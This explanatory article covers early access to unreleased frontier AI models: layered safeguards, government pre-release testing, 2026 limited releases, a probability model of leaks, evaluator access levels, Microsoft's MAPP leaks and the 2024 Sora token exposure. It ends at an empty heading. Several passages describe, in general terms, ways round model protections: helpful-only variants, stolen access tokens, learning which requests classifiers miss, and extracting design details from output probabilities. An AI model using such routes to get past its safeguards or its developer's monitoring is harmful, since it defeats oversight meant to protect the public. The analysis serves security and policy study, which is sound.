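# Leaks and misuse of early access to unreleased frontier AI models

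## Who gets access to AI models before release, and what they get

Early access is the use of an AI model, or of confidential information about it, by people outside the company that built it, before the model's general release. At general release, anyone can sign up or pay to use the model. Companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, give early access to artists, customers, contractors, safety testers, government agencies and organisations that maintain important software. A model is considered unreleased until general release, even if its developer has announced it. Developers often announce a model but offer it only to organisations they choose. This is called a limited release, and it became common in 2026 for models that are good at breaking into computer systems.

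### From the end of training to general release

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer adjusts in training until the model produces useful text. Late in training, the developer also shapes how the model behaves and adds the earliest safeguards (measures against misuse) by training it to refuse certain requests. Staff then start to use the model in their own work, often to write code. Outside testers try it while the developer is still making changes, a limited release may follow, and general release comes last. These steps overlap considerably. For instance, OpenAI's outside testers were due to keep attacking GPT-5.6 Sol during its limited release in June 2026.

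Much of the protection against misuse is outside the model's weights. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes several such layers for that model. Programs called classifiers check the output for signs of misuse while the model is writing it. If a classifier finds a likely violation in a high-risk case, the system can pause while a larger model reviews the conversation, and it withholds the answer if that model classifies the content as disallowed. Flagged activity can also trigger a review of the whole account. Because these layers run on the developer's servers, the developer can tighten, loosen or leave them off for each group of users.

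Some protections now have to start before a model's release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September 2026, Critical for cybersecurity, a level none of its earlier models had reached. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's own rules require safeguards for such a model even while only employees use it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, the company encrypted the model's checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), tightened control over who could reach them, and set up monitoring that alerts people who can stop a job. It also required the model to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use, and restricted its use for a period before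 making it available to staff at large as a coding agent.

Other protections took effect at release. OpenAI extended its monitoring for unauthorised actions by the model to all outside use in which Astra operates tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company had also trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users it flags as high risk. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) similarly divides that model's protections into training, safeguards during use, and monitoring and account enforcement after launch. These are the companies' own accounts, and they are better evidence of the order of the steps than of how well each one worked.

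The safeguard gap is the difference between a model's protections during early access and its protections at general release. It depends heavily on who receives the model. People who measure what a model can do usually want it without safeguards, because a refusal hides an ability, and OpenAI ran many of its own published tests of Astra without the outer layers of protection. Customers in a preview may instead get safeguards that are, if anything, stricter than those planned for the public. OpenAI warned early users of GPT-5.6, for example, that its safeguards would sometimes block or delay legitimate work, and planned to use their complaints to reduce needless blocks before wider release.

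### Who gets in, and why

Developers give ordinary users early access because they want to know what people think of a product. Android Authority's *Want Gemini features before everyone else?* reports that Google takes a limited number of "power users" into its Gemini App Trusted Tester Program, where they try unreleased features and give feedback. Artists had a similar role with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, until some of them gave the public access to it in protest in November 2024. Business customers use models for real work, which is hard to imitate in a test, and help developers learn whether a model is worth its price.

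Developers give contractors access because they need people to write test questions, grade answers or try to provoke bad behaviour, and this work requires the model. Outside firms supply these workers, and there can be several employers between them and the developer. They are not chosen for their standing, as a bank or a hospital might be. In April 2026, outsiders reached Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor.

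External evaluators are organisations that test a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. They may have skills the developer lacks, and the public trusts their findings more than a company's assessment of its own work. OpenAI used outside experts to attack the safeguards on GPT-5.6, a practice known as red-teaming. For Astra, it worked with Gray Swan, a company that tests how well AI systems withstand hostile instructions. Evaluators usually work under contracts that limit what they may do and publish.

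More outsiders will soon examine AI models. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI developers have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. To monitor model safety, the auditors will presumably need access to some models before release.

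Organisations that defend critical software have a more urgent reason to want early access. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or to exploit it. Defenders who get a strong model some months before attackers have an equally strong one can use that time to patch flaws. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic put that interval at 6 to 12 months, after which it expected many other developers to have comparable models and possibly to release them without safeguards.

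Defenders also often need models with fewer safeguards, because their requests to find a vulnerability in a program look the same as an attacker's. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were running into high refusal rates. In August, OpenAI responded by offering vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of a publicly available model, through its Daybreak programme.

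### What a recipient holds, and what can leak

Most early users reach the model through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the servers where the model runs and receive the answers. The weights stay on those servers, so these users never have a copy of the model. The operator can record what users ask, run classifiers on the replies and close accounts.

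A user's software attaches an access token to each request to show that the request comes from an approved account. The token is a secret string of characters that works much like a password, so anyone who copies it can use the model as if they were the account holder until the developer cancels it. A large programme creates many such tokens. Participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for early use of Mythos Preview, could reach the model through Anthropic's own API or through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

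Once someone has a copy of a model's weights, the developer cannot take it back. With enough computing power, that person can run the model without the developer's classifiers or monitoring, and can retrain it to stop refusing requests.

Access, weights and information can therefore all leak. In a leak of access, unauthorised people can use the model but don't have a copy, so the developer can cut them off once it notices. In a leak of weights, they obtain the numbers that make up the model, and the developer can't cut them off. A leak of information reveals facts about an unreleased model or how it is built, such as its abilities, design or launch date. Evaluators may hold a good deal of this information. OpenAI says that early access to ChatGPT Agent, its product that carries out tasks on a computer, helped a team at the US government's testing centre build an early understanding of the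 system's architecture. The team later attacked the released version.

### Governments as testers and gatekeepers

That centre is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before the public can use them. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so the new ones brought the total to five developers, as The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* points out.

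NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were unreleased at the time. The agreements also cover assessment after release, so the total is not a count of models tested before release.

Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards so that its staff can measure abilities relevant to national security. Evaluators from across the government may also take part, and an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce gives regular feedback. The agreements also support testing in classified environments. NIST did not specify in the announcement whether developers hand over weights for this or run the models themselves, which greatly affects what could leak.

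By November the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

Testing was by then part of a wider scheme. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The law firm Taft sets out its main terms in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Officials were to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of models, and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They were also to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

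- A developer can ask the government whether its model crosses the threshold.
- It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners.
- It can work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30 days therefore fall before the limited release, so the government gets access before even the most favoured customers. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

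The order bars reading these provisions as a mandatory licence, but practice has been less clear. On 26 June, before the framework existed, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller related models to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI says only that it told the government about the partners' participation, while Quartz (2026) describes the partners as government-vetted. Quartz also reports that the general rollout on 9 July followed approval by the administration. OpenAI complied but objected to making such a process the long-term default, arguing that it keeps the best tools from users and defenders.

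*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finalised the framework in August. The White House did not publish it, and in mid-October outsiders still did not know which models it covered or whether it barred developers from sharing models with other governments. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. The GPT-5.6 episode gives that description some support, because a company that waits for approval before releasing a model to the public acts much like a licence holder, whatever the order's wording.

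Foreign governments want access as well. The day before Trump signed the order, the European Commission confirmed that it had reached an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos, according to PPC Land (2026). In late September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, would not get to test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share models with the institute before release. It then reversed that request, according to a Telegraph report that The Straits Times carried on 12 October as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

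### The limited releases of 2026

Project Glasswing began in early April 2026, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain widely used software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, along with more than 40 other organisations, and promises up to $100 million in usage credits. By June, the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 security flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic was then adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements first. It thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need such tools.

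Anthropic wrote at the time that general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. By the end of the month it had launched Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted partners and Fable 5, a version with safeguards, for wider use. The US government then ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* reports that Anthropic blocked everyone to comply, and began restoring access on 1 July after the Commerce Department lifted the restriction.

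The current generation is split the same way. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 as "the same underlying model". The public can use Fable 5.2, which has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas. Mythos 5.2, the version without those limits, remains restricted to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists, with no announced date for general access.

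OpenAI similarly released Astra to a limited set of organisations first, on 3 September, and planned to give paying ChatGPT customers and API developers access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). By the end of that month, Astra was powering OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots. OpenAI limited the model's advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders through a tier called Daybreak Blue. On 5 November, it released a dedicated version for vulnerability research, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026).

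Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reports that at the start of October Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public and gave it to vetted cybersecurity experts, and that it voluntarily offered the US government early access. The experts got access through the Fairwind Program, which Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes as a head start for high-priority defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reports that these users got the model without its guardrails. Google said paid API customers and AI Ultra subscribers would be next, but Kanchwala, in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*, notes that at launch it gave no date for general release.

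## Reasons to expect that access before release costs more than access after it

Some early users of an unreleased model might misuse it or give others access, but people also misuse models after release. The extra harm from early access is therefore only the harm that someone could not do later with an ordinary account. Five differences between the periods before and after release could make this extra harm large. Several other facts about early access reduce it, and the balance depends on quantities that nobody has measured well.

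### What is different before release

If an unreleased model can do nothing that public models cannot, a thief gains little from it. The model's lead over public models therefore limits the damage a leak can do, and controlled tests can measure that lead task by task. The lead matters most where attackers and defenders compete. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) treats computer security as a game in which the developer first decides who gets a model and when, and then a defender and an attacker compete. In this game, how well the defender does depends on the gap between the two sides' AI, regardless of how capable AI is overall.

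When attackers and defenders get the same model, it speeds up the attackers' work more, because they only have to turn a flaw into a working weapon, while defenders have to build and test a patch. Giving defenders the model first makes up for this. In simulations, it was the developer's best choice in 80–95% of cases, though that percentage depends on estimates from language models standing in for a panel of experts. If the model leaked to an attacker, defenders would lose their head start.

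The leaked version may also have fewer safeguards than anything the public will get. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that outside evaluators have received "helpful-only" variants, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. An attacker could ask such a model for harmful help directly. With a public account, the attacker would have to trick the model or split the task into innocent-looking pieces, and might lose the account.

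However, this safeguard gap doesn't always close at release. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme checks the identity of security workers and gives them stronger hacking abilities. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) reports that OpenAI has described expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, alongside a more permissive model called GPT-5.4-Cyber. Someone who stole one of those accounts would get past many of the usual refusals, even if the ordinary version had been on sale for months. Some of the risk that seems to come from early access therefore comes from privileged access, which can be given before or after release.

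Early users can also learn things that ordinary customers never do, such as which requests a classifier fails to catch. The developer can't revoke this knowledge the way it can close a stolen account. If it fixes the weakness before release, the leaked information loses most of its value. Otherwise, the same requests work on the public version, and most of the harm comes after release, when far more people can use the model.

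Developers may also have to set up early access in a hurry. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside evaluators rarely get a model more than a few weeks before launch. Staff have to create accounts, set permissions and agree terms for each group while preparing the launch. Unusual activity is also harder to spot, because a new model has no history of ordinary use to compare it with. Evaluators imitate attackers, so their requests constantly set off the developer's usual alarms. If the developer turns those alarms off, it may miss an intruder who is using an evaluator's account. All this is plausible, but it doesn't establish that access systems are weaker before release on average, because a developer can watch ten accounts much more closely than ten million.

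The last difference is that many defenders have not yet fixed their systems before release. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared large US technology firms that had early use of Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing with Chinese and Russian technology firms that did not. The firms with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, relative to the firms without it, and fixed reported vulnerabilities as quickly as before. Attackers exploited about the same number of vulnerabilities as before. The share exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, mainly because attackers were already exploiting a smaller share at the time of disclosure.

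Attackers had apparently not found the additional flaws. Someone who obtained the same model in those months could also have searched for them before they were fixed. Mosk found no evidence that attackers exploited them, although such data would not include undetected attacks. Firms outside the programme would be more exposed to a leak, because they had no such model to search their own code. They got some indirect help, because independent researchers who sell their findings reported fewer flaws in the Glasswing firms' code and more in other firms'.

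### What limits the cost

Early access usually involves far fewer people than general release, so the total harm may be smaller even if each early user can do more harm than an ordinary customer. However, *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* points out that while a fully closed model can reduce misuse, it also narrows the benefit to defenders and makes that benefit depend on the developer's private choices about who gets access.

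The developer also knows who the early recipients are. They have contracts and reputations to lose, and an investigator can start from a short list of suspects. This deters recipients from deliberate misuse more than it deters an outsider who has copied a recipient's token. The developer may still know little about the individual users, since one recipient may be a bank with thousands of employees.

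A developer can cut off leaked access, but this doesn't undo what an intruder has already done with the model. A list of unpatched flaws, for example, remains useful after the account is closed.

Finally, public release may soon remove most of the difference. A tester who leaks access two weeks before launch gives outsiders two weeks with a model they were about to get anyway, though the leaked version may have fewer safeguards. Competing models can also reduce the difference. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a mathematical study of when developers should release weights to the public, finds that the benefit of a head start vanishes as adversaries find substitutes faster. If the head start is the only benefit of waiting, and waiting has any downside, the best delay is then zero. By the same reasoning, an attacker who can soon get an equally good model elsewhere gains little from a stolen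 one, so the value of a head start and the harm from losing it tend to shrink together.

### A simple model of leaks

Suppose a developer gives a model to n recipients, each of whom has the same probability p of leaking it during the programme, independently of the others. One recipient keeps it safe with probability 1 − p, and all of them do so with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

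1 − (1 − p)^n

At p = 0.5%, the chance is about 5% with ten recipients and about 78% with 300. These numbers are illustrative, because there is no good estimate of p for AI models. The table below also includes 50 and 200 recipients, roughly the size of Project Glasswing at its start and after its planned expansion in June.

| Chance that each recipient leaks | 10 recipients | 50 recipients | 200 recipients | 300 recipients |
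|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 26% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 63% | 78% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% | over 99% |

If each recipient independently has a 0.5% chance of causing a leak, a leak becomes more likely than not at 139 recipients. Better security at each recipient can make up for a larger group. For example, 300 recipients at 0.1% carry about the same risk as 60 at 0.5%.

Recipients differ in how careful they are, and the least careful can account for most of the risk. If nine recipients each have a 0.1% chance of leaking and a tenth has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one leak is about 11%, nearly all of it from the tenth. Choosing mostly reputable partners is therefore not enough if one of them relies on a careless supplier.

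The harm from a leak depends on three other quantities. One is the exposure window, which runs from the leak until the developer cuts off access or the model becomes public, whichever comes first. The others are the capability lead and the safeguard gap, which together determine how much extra harm an intruder can do per day. If both are zero, the extra harm is zero as well. Each can do some damage alone, but they are worse in combination, because a stronger model is more useful to an attacker when it doesn't refuse. As a rough approximation:

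expected extra harm = expected number of leaks × exposure window × extra harm per day

If each recipient has a 0.5% chance of causing a leak, the expected number of leaks is 0.05 for a programme with ten recipients and 1.5 for one with 300. If the developer of the small programme takes 60 days to notice a leak and the developer of the large one takes a single day, the small programme has an average of 3 days of unauthorised use and the large one has 1.5. Fast detection can therefore matter more than a short list of recipients. This calculation assumes that every day does equal harm, which is doubtful, since an intruder who knows what to look for may do most of the harm in the first few hours.

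Leaks may also be correlated. Suppose 300 recipients all get access through the same contractor, and the model can leak only if that contractor is breached. If the chance of a breach is 0.5%, so is the chance of a leak, compared with 78% if each recipient independently had a 0.5% chance of leaking. But a breach would expose all 300 accounts at once, so the expected number of leaks is still 1.5. More realistically, a shared contractor adds to each recipient's own risk. If the contractor has a 5% chance of being breached, the chance of at least one leak rises from about 5% to nearly 10% for ten recipients, but only from 78% to 79% for 300. A small programme therefore has relatively more to gain from checking the suppliers its members share.

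The calculation also changes if the developer never releases the model. Recipients then hold access indefinitely, and each period is another chance to leak. With 50 recipients and p = 0.5% per six-month period, the chance of at least one leak is 22% in the first half-year but 78% over three years, the same as for 300 recipients in a single period. Because no general release will end the exposure, the developer has to find and close any leak.

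The capability lead shrinks as other developers catch up, but the safeguard gap can last longer. For instance, an intruder with access to the restricted Claude Mythos 5.2 would gain only the abilities that its public version, Fable 5.2, blocks or limits. The intruder would keep that advantage until the access ended or comparable models became available without such limits.

### The argument for giving evaluators more access

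Advocates of giving external evaluators deeper access to models have had to consider these risks. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that short and shallow access causes evaluators to miss dangerous abilities. They consider leaks unlikely but describe several ways outsiders with deeper access could do damage.

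Evaluators who can retrain a model and examine its safety classifiers would learn how to bypass its protections, and this knowledge would help attackers if it leaked. An evaluator could also misuse the model directly. Charnock and colleagues give, as an extreme example, a malicious evaluator using a helpful-only version to assist with a cyberattack. Evaluators could also work out trade secrets from the technical data they receive. For example, they can infer a model's size and parts of its design if it returns the probabilities it assigns to possible next words.

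They propose three levels of access, which show how these risks differ:

- Level 1 lets evaluators send the model requests and read its answers and reasoning. It already includes helpful-only versions and the ability to switch off classifiers.
- Level 2 adds retraining on the evaluator's own data, word probabilities and the classifiers' responses.
- Level 3 adds the model's internal calculations, full access to the classifiers and more than 20 business days of testing.

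Much of the safeguard gap is thus already present at Level 1, the lowest level. Higher levels mainly let evaluators learn more about the model and, at the top level, have it for longer. Keeping evaluators at Level 1 would therefore give limited reassurance to a developer worried about someone using its model for an attack, and more to one worried about its trade secrets.

The evidence for these risks varies. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini and colleagues, 2024), which Charnock and colleagues cite, showed that design details can be extracted from word probabilities. As its title indicates, the attack worked on a model already in service, so it supports concern about this type of access both before and after release. The malicious evaluator is hypothetical. Charnock and colleagues reviewed published evaluation reports, standards and other research, but they don't count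 leaks or estimate how often evaluators cause them. They also note that no outside evaluator had yet tried Level 3's deepest forms of access on a closed commercial model, so there was no record to show how safe such access was.

An evaluator who works for several developers might also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. On this risk, Charnock and colleagues cite a study of financial auditors, *Client Concerns About Information Spillovers from Sharing Audit Partners* (Kang, Lennox and Pandey, 2021). It found that competing companies are less likely to share an individual audit partner when they think a leak of information would harm them more, but that this concern doesn't stop them from sharing an audit office. This is evidence that companies worry about such leaks, but not that the leaks happen. When companies were unconcerned, sharing a partner could lower fees and reduce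 accounting errors.

More recent research comes closer to measuring what auditors pass on. Tian, Yan and Zuo (2026), in *Do Shared Auditors Facilitate Follow-on Innovation?*, found that companies using the same local audit office cite 6.6% more of each other's patents. Similar companies might simply choose the same auditors, so they also studied the 2002 collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which forced its clients to find new auditors. Pairs of companies that ended up sharing an office as a result increased their citations of each other by 6.0%.

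Because patents are public, auditors could have produced this result without revealing secrets, by helping clients recognise which published inventions were worth using. An AI evaluator could similarly learn from one developer which of several published methods works, and that knowledge might shape its later advice to a competitor even if the evaluator disclosed no confidential details. Confidentiality agreements are hard to enforce against this kind of influence, which is one reason to consider on-site work and cooling-off periods between clients.

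Charnock and colleagues suggest many remedies for the more direct risks. Evaluators can study a model through an interface that doesn't expose its weights, using accounts that expire automatically and show only what each person needs. Logs can record which files they open and what they do. Contracts can require confidentiality and set rules for testing, and a developer can keep its most sensitive documents in a supervised reading room. Other industries use such measures routinely, so they are practical. But logs help only if someone reads them in time, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers may not have staff with the experience or time to run these measures.

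They also argue that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the downsides, since developers often pay for outside assessments that no law requires. This is weak evidence about deeper access, because developers chose those assessments at levels of access they were already comfortable giving. Developers also weigh the benefits and downsides to themselves, while much of the harm from a leaked hacking model would fall on other people.

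### Microsoft's early warnings to security firms

Microsoft has given outsiders a similar head start for years. It releases security patches on a fixed Tuesday each month, and shortly beforehand it tells security companies about the flaws through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP). The companies use the details to write rules that detect or block attacks, which gives their customers some protection before they install the patch. Microsoft requires members to sign a confidentiality agreement and excludes firms that sell tools for attacking systems, because the details can also help an attacker, as can a model that finds vulnerabilities.

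In 2012, some of the information that Microsoft had shared with MAPP members leaked. Microsoft's *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020* (Wee, 2012) reports that the company learned of public attack code on 15 March, two days after it patched the flaw, and that the code appeared to match details shared with members. By May, Microsoft had concluded that a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, had breached its confidentiality agreement. *MAPP Update* (Wee, 2012) announced the firm's removal and tighter controls on the programme. Network Computing's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor After Windows Exploit Leak* reports that Microsoft did not say how it had traced the leak or exactly what DPTech had done.

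This case shows that a vetted recipient can break its agreement. The known damage was limited because the code could crash a computer but not take it over, and customers who had installed the patch were safe. Knowing who the members were helped Microsoft remove the one responsible, but only after the details had become public.

The events of 2025 were more serious, but the evidence of a leak is weaker. They involved flaws in SharePoint, software for storing and sharing documents, in the version that customers run on their own servers. Satter's *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* reports that Microsoft told MAPP members about the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. The patches were due on 8 July. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) dates the first apparent attempts to exploit the flaws to 7 July. It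 attributes attacks to two Chinese state groups and a third group based in China, which was using the flaws to install ransomware by 18 July.

Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which studies software flaws, believed that a MAPP leak had enabled the attacks. His argument, reported in SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak*, rests largely on timing, since the first notices went out two weeks before the patch and attacks began the day before it. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025) cited unnamed sources who said Microsoft was investigating the possibility. In August, Microsoft declined to tell Satter where the investigation stood. China denied involvement in the hacking.

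The timing makes a leak plausible, but there are other explanations. Someone had discovered the flaws by May, well before the first notice, and attackers could have found them independently. The July patches were also incomplete, and Microsoft later issued new updates for related flaws, including a flaw that let attackers bypass an earlier fix. Attackers could have found such gaps by studying the first patches, without inside information. Even if a leak explains the attempts on 7 July, it may not explain most of the damage that followed.

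Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reports that Microsoft nonetheless limited early notice for programme members in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government. Such a law violates the model's assumption that leaks are independent, because every firm in the country must pass the details on, however honest its staff are. These members now get general information, without sample attack code, six hours before the patches are released. Under Microsoft's older rules, the lowest tier got 24 hours. The most trusted tier with a published schedule still gets five days.

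MAPP has operated through more than 170 monthly releases since the 2012 leak. FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025) mentions another suspected leak, involving flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software. One confirmed leak and two suspected ones is a low rate for that many releases, although the count excludes leaks that nobody noticed. Using this rate as p for AI models would be a mistake. A MAPP notice describes particular flaws that Microsoft is about to patch, while someone with a leaked model can look for flaws that no one has started to fix. However, an AI developer can monitor how people use its model and cut off their access, whereas Microsoft cannot recall a notice once a member has read it.

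Microsoft's remedy would also be difficult to copy. Microsoft can shorten a warning to six hours because the patch is nearly ready and the recipient has a narrow task. Evaluators need much longer with a model. Charnock and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and defenders searching large amounts of code may need months.

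## Invited testers who passed on access or model files

Some people with legitimate early access to an AI model have let others use the model itself, whereas the leaks from Microsoft's programme involved descriptions of software flaws. In the best-documented case, a group of artists let the public use Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator, in a protest on 26 November 2024. In two earlier cases, people leaked copies of a model's weights: Meta's LLaMA in 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral, known as Miqu, in 2024.

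### The artists and their terms

OpenAI announced Sora, a model that made short videos from written descriptions, in February 2024 and then invited visual artists, designers and filmmakers to try it. According to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), more than 300 early users in over 60 countries sent the model more than 500,000 requests in about nine months. A separate group of red-teamers in nine countries tried to make it produce prohibited material.

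OpenAI wanted to learn how to make the tool useful to creative professionals, and the artists influenced it. After they explained how a visible watermark got in the way of their work, for example, OpenAI decided to let paying customers download videos without one. The company also used requests from the early testing to build evaluations of its safeguards.

The artists had free access. TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s Sora video generator appears to have leaked* reports that, according to OpenAI, they had no obligation to give feedback or even use the tool. They only had to use it "responsibly" and keep confidential details to themselves during development. OpenAI did not tell TechCrunch what responsible use meant or which details it considered confidential. Some testers had a formal contract. Tech.co's *Artists Leak OpenAI Sora Model in Protest at “Unpaid Labor”* (2024) reports that André Allen Anjos,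 a musician who had access but took no part in the protest, said most of the artists were excited to be involved. He could not say much more because of a nondisclosure agreement.

### What the protesters did

The protesters, who called themselves Sora PR Puppets, put a page on Hugging Face, a website for sharing and demonstrating AI models. Visitors could type a description to request a video. The page sent each description to OpenAI's servers with access tokens that apparently came from the early access programme. The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024) reports that Tibor Blaho, a developer who examined the code, found that it connected directly to Sora's API with fixed login data.

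The PR Puppets account on Hugging Face contained one demonstration page and no model files, and the weights stayed on OpenAI's servers throughout. Several headlines wrongly said that the artists had leaked the model.

An open letter to "corporate AI overlords" accompanied the page. Jake Elwes, an artist who helped to organise the protest, later published the full text; Elwes (2024), in *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction*, also gives the group's reasons. The letter says that OpenAI had promised the artists a role as early testers, red-teamers and creative partners, but was using them for "art washing", which meant persuading the world that Sora was a useful tool for artists. It makes three main complaints:

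- Hundreds of artists were finding bugs, giving feedback and doing experimental work without pay for a company valued at $150 billion.
- The main reward was a competition in which OpenAI would choose a few Sora films to screen, which was worth far less than the publicity OpenAI received.
- OpenAI had to approve every video before an artist could share it.

The protesters did not object to AI as an artistic tool. They recommended four open-source video generators and encouraged artists to train models on their own data. They also said they were giving everyone the chance to try what had been offered to about 300 artists.

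About 20 people took part, some of them anonymously. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI’s Sora reportedly leaked by protesting artists* (2024) reports that more than 600 artists signed the letter. Anyone could sign, so this number indicates how much sympathy the protest attracted but is weak evidence of how many of Sora's testers agreed with it.

The page worked for about three hours. TechCrunch found that it was down by 12:01 p.m. Eastern time. OpenAI suspended access for every artist in the programme, including the large majority who had no part in the protest. A spokesperson said the company had "temporarily paused user access while we look into this", according to Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*. OpenAI did not explain why it suspended everyone. It may not have known at first whose tokens the page was using, or may have worried that other testers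 would do the same.

In its reply to the letter, OpenAI said that participation was voluntary and that hundreds of artists had helped it decide which features and safeguards to work on first. It also said it had been glad to give them free access and would keep supporting them through grants and events. The statement did not address the complaint about approving videos.

### Whether the protest was justified

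In its system card, published two weeks later, OpenAI credited the artists with improvements to a product it was about to sell, which supports part of the protesters' complaint. The artists volunteered, but that doesn't settle whether OpenAI should have paid them, since people often volunteer for work that deserves pay.

However, free use of Sora was valuable. At launch, the most expensive plan that included it cost $200 a month, so nine months at that price would have cost about $1,800. In Domus' *We tested Sora, the AI that creates videos with ChatGPT* (2024), another of the early artists calls the terms "more than fair". This artist valued the head start over other professionals, the publicity and the trips at OpenAI's expense, and entered the competition despite its low prizes of around $1,500. The artist also points out that the protesters had enjoyed the same benefits for months and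 gave them up only shortly before the public release.

The article also contradicts the letter about what artists were allowed to publish. The article says they could publish what they made as long as they respected intellectual property rights, whereas the protesters say OpenAI had to approve everything first. Both accounts could be honest if OpenAI gave artists different terms or relaxed the rules during the year. Of the protesters' complaints, the one about approval bears most directly on whether testers could criticise the product, and it remains unresolved.

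In *Reply to Dear Corporate AI Overlords Letter*, Boucher (2024) asks why the artists signed up. Boucher, who also makes art with AI, argues that companies routinely rely on unpaid work from their users and that inviting artists is obviously part of their publicity. But Boucher also thinks companies should pay artists who help build these tools and listen to them.

The protesters also raised intellectual property, with Elwes asking why artists should respect OpenAI's if OpenAI doesn't respect theirs. OpenAI said it trained Sora partly on publicly available material, much of it from standard research datasets and copies of web pages, and many artists object to companies using their work this way without permission. Marc Rotenberg, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research organisation in Washington, told Goldman that the leak was "deeply ironic", because OpenAI's founders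 had intended its research to be open to all. He thought anyone who took that mission seriously would celebrate what the artists did.

These arguments are stronger as criticism of OpenAI than as a defence of opening the model to strangers. The artists could have published the letter without the page, although it would probably have attracted less attention. Publishing the page also caused roughly 280 other testers to lose access, at least temporarily, without their agreement. The protesters went ahead expecting to lose their own access to Sora and to any future OpenAI programme. According to Artnet's *Artists With Early Access to A.I. Tool Release Blistering Open Letter*, they declined to answer when asked whether a public release would end their concerns about gatekeeping.

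### How much damage it did

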